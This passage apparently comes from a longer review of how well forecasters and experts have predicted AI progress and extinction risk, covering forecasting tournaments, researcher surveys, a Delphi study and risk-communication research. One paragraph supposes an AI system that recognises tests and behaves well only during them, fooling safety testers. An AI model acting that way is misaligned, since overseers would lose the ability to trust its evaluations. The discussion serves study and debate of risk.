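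These results refute the claim that forecasting 25 years ahead is always useless, but they support little more. The groups were small, and participants spent only about a minute on each country. They answered in steps of ten percentage points, so they had to round a 3% risk down to zero, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and his co-authors admit that they chose slow-moving subjects and that the period was calm.

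The results on nuclear war are the most relevant to AI. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the other participants gave 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others (lower scores are better). Forecasters can therefore build an excellent record in a quiet period by dismissing catastrophes, and an organisation that promotes them on that record may select people who will miss the next catastrophe.

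Tetlock and his co-authors recommend a different scoring rule for such questions, the logarithmic score, which gives a forecaster a penalty of −ln(*p*) when an event to which they gave probability *p* happens. Someone who gave it 10% gets a penalty of 2.3, and someone who gave it 1% gets 4.6. Their Brier scores would be 0.81 and 0.98, which hardly distinguishes between them. The logarithmic rule gives people a stronger reason not to round small risks down to zero, though it still cannot score a catastrophe that happens after the tournament ends.

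### Science fiction writers and early AI researchers

Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, takes a more hopeful view of the long-range record. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether people who say we cannot foresee the effects of AI are right about foresight in general. He had the research group Arb collect predictions about technology from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He picked writers who were famous for their stories rather than for being right.

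Arb scored predictions that the science fiction writers Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein made about events at least 30 years ahead. Of the predictions it could clearly score, Asimov was right on 44%, Clarke on 47% and Heinlein on 32%. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on their phone screens and only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thinks the writers did about as well as expected of thoughtful people who were not trying very hard, and that the more careful forecasts people now make about AI should do better.

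The percentages are less impressive than they seem, partly because they leave out predictions that Arb marked as ambiguous or near misses. If those count as failures, Asimov falls to 35%, Clarke to 40% and Heinlein to 28%. It is also much easier to predict correctly that something will become more important than to get a date and a number right, so we can't judge much from a hit rate unless we know how hard the predictions were. On the predictions Arb considered difficult, Heinlein got one right and 16 wrong.

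Working harder does not guarantee a better forecast either. An elaborate model of future technology may depend mainly on one quantity that its author had to guess, such as how much cheaper computing will become, and the forecast is then about as uncertain as the guess. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reasoned in detail from trends in computing, but nearly three times as many of his 1999 predictions for 2019 were false or mostly false as were true or mostly true. He relied heavily on one idea, accelerating growth, so he looks like one of Tetlock's hedgehogs.

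Karnofsky's most useful point is that a forecaster can be overconfident and still know something. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a book of forecasts, and a later study judged about 45% of them accurate. Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener were 90% to 95% sure of their forecasts. If they had put 90% on every forecast, their Brier score (lower is better) would have been 0.45. If they had put 45% on each, with no better idea of which would come true, it would have been about 0.25. Calibration training can fix this kind of overconfidence.

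Early forecasts about AI itself had the same fault. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He was wrong, as he had been about chess. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) collected decades of such predictions and could extract a date for human-level AI from 95 of them. Regardless of when they were writing, forecasters tended to put that date 15 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, but they accepted a correction after AI Impacts traced this finding to a spreadsheet error.

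Simon's failure shows that expert knowledge of a technology is not enough to predict when it will arrive. It does not show that the newer methods would fail on AI, because he gave no probability, had no forecasting record, and had not been asked to consider how similar predictions had turned out.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Experts are sometimes very good at judging a situation at a glance. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of intuition, and Gary Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, whose intuition often works. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set out to explain when each of them was right. They agreed that intuition can be trusted only when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has had a chance to learn them through plenty of practice and prompt, clear feedback. An expert's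 confidence is not a good guide to whether a judgement is accurate.

Chess meets both conditions, but long-range political forecasting meets neither very well, which helps explain Tetlock's results. When people have no experience from which to learn sound intuitions, using a base rate and a panel is usually safer than relying on one person's hunch.

Some practical questions about AI meet both conditions. An engineer who has trained many models can often tell within hours that something has gone wrong, because the model's error normally falls along a smooth curve. Someone who tries to get past a chatbot's safeguards learns within seconds whether an attempt worked, although the developer may change the system the next day. Forecasts of how well the next model will do on a test can be checked every few months, which still allows some learning. But the effects of a new law may take years to appear,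 and by then many other things will have changed.

Prompt feedback can also be misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth described an early twentieth-century doctor who was famous for recognising typhoid before patients had any symptoms. He examined their tongues with his fingers without washing his hands between patients, and so infected the people whose illness he predicted. Safety testers could make a similar mistake with an AI system that recognises tests and behaves well only during them. Each successful test would wrongly increase their trust in the system.

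The question of whether an AI much more capable than people would escape their control is very far from meeting these conditions. There are no past cases to learn from, and the first clear feedback might come too late to use. Someone who has worked on AI for thirty years may have better arguments about it than a newcomer, but they have had no chance to train their intuition on it.

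## How forecasts and expert estimates about AI have fared

Nobody can yet check an estimate of the chance that AI will escape human control. But forecasters have also made many narrower predictions, such as how AI would score on standard tests, and enough of these can now be checked to show how well people judged AI's progress.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The institute asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts 172 questions about threats to humanity, and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The tournament ended about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most people had never used a large language model.

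By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. On four tests, AI systems had done much better than most participants expected. The figures below, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, are the probabilities each group gave to the results AI systems later achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
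| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four events were closely related because progress in large language models raised the scores on all of them, so a forecaster who misjudged that progress would be wrong about all four. They were therefore more likely to happen together than four unrelated events with a 10% chance each, which would all happen only once in 10,000 tries.

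The same caution applies to comparing the two groups. Dividing each expert probability by the superforecasters' figure and multiplying the four ratios favours the experts by a factor of about 65, but this calculation is valid only if the four results were independent. If all four reflected a single surprise, the factor is between two and four, and the experts' lead is weak evidence that they will do better next time.

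Participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median domain expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts were further off both times. They seem to have expected faster technical change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

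Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored about as badly as the bottom 3% of participants. The median of everyone's forecasts was also considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, as one would expect when people make different mistakes.

But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Even the median forecast did not beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, a person who wanted to know about the next three years would have done as well by extending the trend as by asking an expert.

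### A panel that keeps forecasting

A single tournament cannot show whether forecasters learn from their mistakes. In mid-2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks new questions of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters, and compares their answers with the public's.

In a survey wave on AI research, held from 20 November to 20 December 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the forecast for 2030.

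The miss was smaller than the percentages suggest. A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that the set contained 15 problems, so 14% is about two problems and 33% is five. When the panelists answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems to those AI systems had already solved. The median expert was still too cautious, but 15 problems are too few to show by how much.

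The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that panelists gave between 20 April and 11 May 2026 with those the same people gave nine months earlier. Panelists rated AI's likely effect by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards rank at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

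The superforecasters had been much more sceptical than the experts in 2022, but now expected some milestones sooner. Panelists estimated when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined this as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. Assuming the panel reaches that agreement before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' 2050.

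They also forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. It was 1.5 hours when the wave opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth experts expected by December had already happened.

Under the experts' forecast, the 80% horizon would grow from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.4 hours in December, doubling about every seven months. METR's 50% horizon had doubled every 113 days for most of 2025, and at that rate the 80% horizon would reach about seven hours by December. The experts' forecast may have been lower because of exponential growth bias, or because they had thought about the trend and expected progress to slow.

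The panel's published figures can be misread. One early question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. A critic replying to the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, complained that the institute had reported the answers as the chance of each scenario. The institute agreed to say in future that the answers were about which scenario best matched reality.

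The critic also doubted that the answers were probabilities. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose "rapid" in 2030 should answer 30, even if they are almost certain that most of the panel will choose something else. This objection seems right, so it would be a mistake to quote the figures as odds of rapid progress.

The institute's fifth wave covered when AI would forecast better than superforecasters. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's forecasting project, argues that the blog summary made superforecasters sound more bullish about AI than the full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a financial interest in how they compare with AI.

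### Forecasters who expected too much

Some forecasters have overestimated the pace of AI progress. The AI Futures Project published the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the project's own review, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The project had expected AI to solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, by mid-2025. The best published score that August was about 75%.

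*AI 2027* has AI match the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after its publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would take about 35 months and happen in early 2028. A year's delay matters to anyone drafting a law, but it is small compared with the gap between *AI 2027* and the median expert's forecasts. The *AI 2027* team graded its own predictions and decided which were precise enough to count, though to its credit it reported a result that counted against it.

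The forecasters have continued to revise their dates. Their November 2026 update, listed in the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. The new date is another forecast, which can be graded once 2027 is over.

### The gap over extinction

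The tournament's participants also estimated the chances of a catastrophe and of human extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives median estimates of 20% from domain experts and 9% from superforecasters for a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. For extinction, the medians were 6% and 1%.

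Superforecasters and experts were furthest apart, in percentage points, on AI. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%, according to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The experts' median is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 10%.

The institute hoped that debate would bring the groups closer together and paid participants for persuading others, but few changed their minds. Several participants who discussed the tournament afterwards blamed its format. They had argued in written comments with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and one said they had waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the question by then. Another thought that strong team identities had made people stubborn. About half the experts dropped out before the end,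 compared with 19% of superforecasters.

The groups also differed in ways unrelated to knowledge. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can and often worry about AI. The institute did not choose its experts at random, so their median may reflect who was willing to spend months on the subject more than what AI experts in general believed.

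The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views about extinction. The most accurate quarter did not give consistently higher or lower estimates than the rest. This is not strong evidence that accuracy is irrelevant, since participants' scores did not differ very much and only some of the 38 questions were about AI. But without a clear link, outsiders cannot simply trust the better forecasters' view, and they have no good way to choose between 0.38% and 3%.

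More questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and domain experts at 9%. The results may not settle much, because the participants most worried about AI and those least worried agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. They expected much the same events over the next few years but disagreed about what those events would lead to.

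The same two kinds of forecaster have also differed over whether AI progress will accelerate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which experts in AI forecasting gave a median chance of 20% that, within the next few years, AI would make as much progress in two years as it made between 2018 and 2024. Superforecasters gave 8%. When asked to assume that AI could do month-long research projects better than human researchers, forecasters' estimates rose to 18%. At least part of the disagreement therefore depends on whether AI gains that ability, which people will be able to observe.

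### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. Two of its questions seem to describe nearly the same event. One is about "high-level machine intelligence", the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is about "full automation of labor", the point when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table shows the year by which researchers gave each an even chance of being feasible.

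| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues, and the last comes from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio. Researchers answered the 2024 survey in December of that year, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

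An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but researchers put it at least half a century later every time. AI Impacts gave the two questions to different random groups, so the contradiction is between the groups' forecasts rather than within any one researcher's answers.

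Grace and colleagues do not know why the two questions drew different answers. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Researchers asked about all occupations had first considered four jobs one at a time, including truck driver and surgeon, and had tried to think of a job that machines would take over last. Perhaps people more readily predict that machines will do every task when they have no particular task in mind.

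A second framing effect appeared in the 2023 survey. Researchers asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task gave answers averaging out to 17 years away. For those asked for the probability at several fixed years, the equivalent figure was 34 years. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year drop since 2022 in the forecast combining both groups, which made headlines as evidence that experts expected the change sooner. That drop was real, because the wording stayed the same between the two surveys. But the framing effects suggest that such surveys are more useful for tracking which way opinion is moving than for predicting a year.

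The answers about extinction seem steadier, at least in 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that researchers that year answered four differently worded questions about outcomes as bad as human extinction, and the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. In the 2024 survey, the median for AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power had risen to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

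In 2023, researchers gave a higher median probability to a narrow AI risk than to the broader risk that includes it, though the narrow one cannot be more likely. When the question covered any way in which AI might cause extinction or disempowerment, 47% of researchers gave it a chance of 10% or more. When it covered only cases caused by people's failure to control AI systems, 51% did. The difference is small and might be chance, but the estimates did not fall when the question was narrower.

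All of these questions invited answers in percentages, and the format may matter more than the wording. In a separate survey by the tournament's organisers, college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Those who saw examples of very unlikely events expressed as odds, such as one in so many thousand, gave estimates that were lower by a factor of nearly a million, which is the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million. AI researchers are used to numbers and would probably be less affected, as Grace and colleagues suspect, but even an effect a hundredth as large would lower estimates by a factor of 10,000.

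AI Impacts sent nearly 20,000 invitations for the 2024 survey, and about 10% of recipients replied. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences from which it drew its invitation list.

A University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and got a different impression, as the title of Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not* shows. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think extinction 5% likely and still be more concerned about misinformation, which is already happening. But politicians who read only one of the surveys would get very different ideas of what scientists think, depending on which one they read.

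### Why experts disagree

If experts disagree about AI because no one can understand it, those who have studied its dangers should be as divided as those who have not. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested how familiar 111 academics, engineers and AI safety researchers were with the arguments about those dangers. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI.

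Their opinions fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

Many of these experts did not know the basic vocabulary of the debate. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. (According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it, which does not match the table.) One third knew equally little about the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with these ideas.

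Field concludes that explaining the concepts might reduce the disagreement. That may be right, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so concern could lead to familiarity as easily as familiarity leads to concern. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which selects for both concern and familiarity. Only 10% of the people invited to the study took part.

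Across the clusters, 43% of respondents agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, but 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. Many sceptics evidently believed the risks were real, even if exaggerated.

Knowing the arguments well doesn't produce agreement either. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. In one comparison, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and Yampolskiy both regarded extinction as unacceptable and agreed about what current systems can do, but disagreed about how fast systems will improve and whether people will be able to recover from failures. On existential risk in general, opponents also differed mostly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and seldom about present facts.

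Podcast guests are not typical experts, and the reasons they give on air may not be why they hold their views. Even so, these guests understand each other's claims and still disagree. LeCun expects a personal AI assistant to block manipulation by other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks unwanted mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine.

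Researchers' views also seem to vary with where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers may see evidence earlier, or they may be more inclined to believe their own work is important, and we cannot tell which from the interviews.

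### A one-in-five chance of what?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Delphi study with a much larger panel. Over three rounds from September to November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. Assuming that governments and companies took no new measures, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by then. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons, and 21% for people using AI to carry out cyberattacks or build weapons.

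These figures are far higher than those in the tournament, where estimates of catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Much of the difference comes from how each one defined a catastrophe. In the tournament it had to kill about 800 million people, whereas in the Delphi study it had only to kill more than 1 million, cost more than $100 billion, or do intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, so an event far less severe than human extinction could meet the financial threshold. The organisers first planned to set that threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that each year.

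Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the risks to infer that at least one catastrophe is likely. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But these risks overlap. An AI system that helped to make a bioweapon, for example, would belong under both of the top two headings. The panel also never estimated the combined chance.

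They list other reasons for caution. The panelists knew about AI risk but had no track record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a study may worry more than their colleagues. Each rated only the risks in their own area, which they may have been particularly concerned about. The levels of harm were hard to compare, since a lasting worldwide dictatorship might be much worse than a million deaths. A slightly different scale could have moved some risks across the 10% line.

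The experts still disagreed about the gravest outcomes after three rounds of feedback. They differed most on the probability of a catastrophe, and they disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, than about risks with one, such as cybercrime. The study is a good guide to which dangers specialists would put first, but a poor source for claims that experts put the chance of an outcome at, say, one in five.

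### Whether governments should use such numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore probabilities of extinction from AI altogether. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that these estimates rest on personal judgement. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and an astronomer with no past collision to go by can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. Neither method works for extinction caused by AI, because it has never happened and nobody has a theory from which to calculate its probability.

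Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on ordinary questions, which is often why people trust a forecaster, does not show that the forecaster can judge very rare events. When an event does not happen, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% get almost the same Brier score. Evaluators would need hundreds of such questions to be likely to detect the difference, and nobody has hundreds of comparable questions about extinction.

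Finally, they argue that when a government restricts what people may do, it owes them reasons they can examine, and that a number based on somebody's intuition does not qualify. They recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

Two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the chance of extinction that differed eightfold, and their accuracy on other questions did not show which group was right. In one survey, changing the format changed the public's answers by a factor of nearly a million. In September 2026, Hinton said that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable to him, but he also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (*Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, International Business Times Australia, 2026).

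Defenders of numerical estimates reply that a government that refuses to state a probability still acts on one, and that stating it lets other people dispute it. Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth and cost a thousandth as much as the catastrophe. The measure is worth its cost only if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. A minister who rejects it as too expensive has either judged the chance to be lower than that or not thought about it.

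People can also agree on the wording of an estimate without noticing that they disagree about the odds. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who was in charge of such estimates, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind when they agreed on the phrase. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who later worked on *AI 2027*, makes a similar case in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He thinks a probability is a clearer way to express how strongly someone believes something, and does not imply any particular amount of knowledge. That is reasonable between people who share the convention, but when a figure reaches a newspaper or a parliament, readers are likely to assume that somebody measured it.

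How much the dispute matters depends on the cost of the precaution. If the measure in the example cost a ten-thousandth of the loss, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%, so the median superforecaster and the median AI expert should both support it. If it cost a thousandth, the superforecaster should oppose it and the expert should support it. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice therefore works well for cheap precautions. For expensive ones, no policy suits every estimate, so whoever decides will have to rely on some judgement of likelihood, however poor. Stating that judgement as a wide range, with the reasons, seems better than giving a single percentage or saying nothing.

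### The errors that the claim predicts

If people could judge AI only by what they had already experienced, their forecasts should underestimate it, because they would expect the future to look too much like the past. Experts' forecasts should be little better than the public's, since neither group has lived through anything like AI. New evidence should not improve forecasts much, because people would not know how to interpret it.

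Most forecasters underestimated AI in both 2022 and 2025. But *AI 2027*, which gave the most thought to an unprecedented future, overestimated it, so unfamiliarity does not always push forecasts in the same direction. A simpler explanation for the superforecasters' caution is that Tetlock's training teaches people to start from base rates. That habit works well on most questions, as the success of the no-change rule shows, but it fails when something starts to change quickly.

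The other two predictions do worse. Overall, experts and superforecasters were far more accurate than the public. They also revised their forecasts in the direction the evidence supported, though perhaps not far enough. Between 2022 and 2024, AI researchers' estimate of when machines will be able to do every task became 18 years earlier, and by 2026 superforecasters had largely caught up with the experts.

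The scored forecasts cannot test the strong form of the claim, that humans cannot conceive of some dangers. Every participant in the tournament knew what a gold medal in mathematics was but wrongly predicted when AI would win one. The organisers wrote the questions, so no question could cover a danger that nobody had conceived of.

Estimates of extinction risk fit the claim better, since they vary enormously and do not converge. But forecasters in the tournament also estimated the risk from nuclear war, which people have studied since 1945. The median domain expert gave a 0.55% chance that nuclear war would cause human extinction by 2100, about seven times the median superforecaster's 0.074%. For AI, the experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological risks. These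 forecasters disagree almost as much about nuclear war as about AI, so the strangeness of AI can't be the main reason they disagree.

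## Whether the public and officials understand AI risk once it is explained

Most voters and legislators will never spend months on questions about AI, as people who enter forecasting tournaments choose to do. They have to make up their minds after a short explanation from a newspaper or an adviser. Since the 1970s researchers have studied how people handle such explanations, mostly for hazards like nuclear power, pesticides and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses.

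### What people mean when they call something risky

In the late 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while professional risk assessors put it 20th. The assessors ranked X-rays 7th, and the League members ranked them 22nd.

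The students and League members considered nuclear power the greatest risk even though they knew that reactors killed few people in a normal year. When the psychologists asked them how many people each of the 30 items killed in an average year, both groups gave nuclear power the lowest figure.

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic explained this by looking at the qualities people see in a hazard, which tended to cluster into two groups. A hazard scores high on "dread" if it seems uncontrollable, deadly, potentially catastrophic, or unfair in who bears the danger and who benefits. It scores high on "unknown risk" if it is new, invisible, slow to show its effects, or poorly understood by science. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. The experts' rankings mostly followed expected deaths.

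Slovic thinks the public's idea of risk includes legitimate concerns that experts leave out. Suppose falls from ladders kill ten people every year, and a chemical plant has one accident a century that kills 1,000 of its neighbours. Both kill ten people a year on average. Someone can know this and still reasonably worry more about the plant, because its neighbours never agreed to the danger and would lose their whole town at once.

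The legal scholar Cass Sunstein replied in 2002 that part of this richness is error. People who dread a technology often forget what they would lose by giving it up, which is a mistake rather than a value judgement. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that Slovic's factors explain only about a fifth of the variation between individuals' judgements. They predict a group's average judgement better.

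An AI system that escaped human control would score high on both dread and unknown risk. Based on Slovic's research, people would probably be more alarmed by it than the expected number of deaths would justify. People in Slovic's surveys tended to be more concerned about novel hazards, which is contrary to the argument that people cannot understand AI because its novelty leaves them with nothing familiar to compare it to.

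People worried too little about radon. Bostrom recounts in *Risk Perceptions* that experts in a 1987 study by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of a list of 31 environmental problems. In polls from about the same time, the public ranked indoor air pollution much lower and worried most about chemical waste and water pollution. Radon is natural, it collects in people's own homes, and no company is to blame for it. The EPA estimates that radon causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths in the United States each year.

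### Finding the gaps that matter

Radon was also one of the first subjects of the mental models approach, a way of writing about risks that M. Granger Morgan, Fischhoff and others developed at Carnegie Mellon University. A mental model is a person's working idea of how something happens. Issues in Science and Technology's *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, by Kara Morgan and Fischhoff, describes five steps:

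1. Ask members of the audience what they have to decide, and ask scientists what they know that bears on it.
2. Draw the scientists' knowledge as a diagram, with an arrow from one factor to another wherever knowing the first should change a prediction about the second.
3. Interview members of the audience with open questions, so that they describe the hazard in their own words.
4. Compare the interviews with the diagram. If people raise something the scientists left out, add it.
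5. Write about the gaps and mistakes that affect the decision, test the draft on readers, and revise it.

People in the radon interviews thought radon contaminated a house permanently, as toxic waste contaminates the ground, a mistake no expert would have guessed. In fact, radon decays within days, and a homeowner can keep more from building up by sealing cracks and installing a fan. Someone who believes the contamination is permanent has little reason to test the house. Explaining the physics of alpha particles would not have corrected this mistake.

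Experts can also use the interviews to correct their own misunderstandings. In Kenya, food safety specialists could not understand why farmers rejected a disinfectant dip for slaughtered chickens until interviews showed that customers feared the chemicals in it.

Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2012) point out in *Development and Evaluation of Communications* that interviews usually reveal far more gaps in understanding than a short text can fill, so writers have to choose which ones to address. They then need a test that separates understanding from memory, because a reader can repeat a sentence from a brochure without understanding it. Solving a problem that the brochure does not mention is much harder without understanding. When Bostrom, Atman and colleagues (1994) compared three radon brochures in *Evaluating Risk Communications*, they had readers think aloud, solve problems, and take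 a true-false test on which they could say how sure they were.

Writing information to help people make a decision can greatly improve both their understanding and their choices. In 2009 the physicians Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch reported two randomised trials of advertisements for prescription drugs. One group saw the real advertisements with their usual small print. The other group saw them with the small print replaced by a table showing what happened to patients who took the drug and to those who did not. In the small-print group, 9% could correctly say how much a cholesterol drug reduced the risk it targeted, compared with 72% of those who got the table. In the trial on heartburn drugs, 68% of those who saw the table chose the better drug, compared with 31% of the others.

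The trials suggested that the public can understand medical statistics, which a reader of those advertisements might have doubted. But the researchers could fill in the table because somebody had already tested the drugs on thousands of patients. Nobody can run a comparable test for an AI takeover. A writer can explain how one might happen and what would make it more or less likely, but has no agreed figure to give.

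People can understand a danger and still not act on it. *Promoting Remedial Response to the Risk of Radon* (1989) describes a survey of New Jersey residents who had found high radon levels in their homes. They were well informed, but their emotions and their plans to fix the problem had little to do with how high the levels were, and too much optimism was more common than overreaction.

A later experiment in Columbus, Ohio, which Neil Weinstein and colleagues published in 1998, shows that a lack of practical help can also hold people back. Among homeowners who already intended to test for radon, 8% of a comparison group ordered a kit. This rose to 10% among those shown a video arguing that their own homes were probably at risk, and to about 33% among those given an order form and a video explaining how to do the test.

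### What the tests of messages about AI measured

Trippenbach and colleagues ran their message test on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. Each of the 1,063 American respondents answered 15 questions. For each question, they read four messages and chose which would most and which would least motivate them to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each respondent saw each message about three times.

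Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last overall. According to the abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme in all demographic groups, but in the results section it ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

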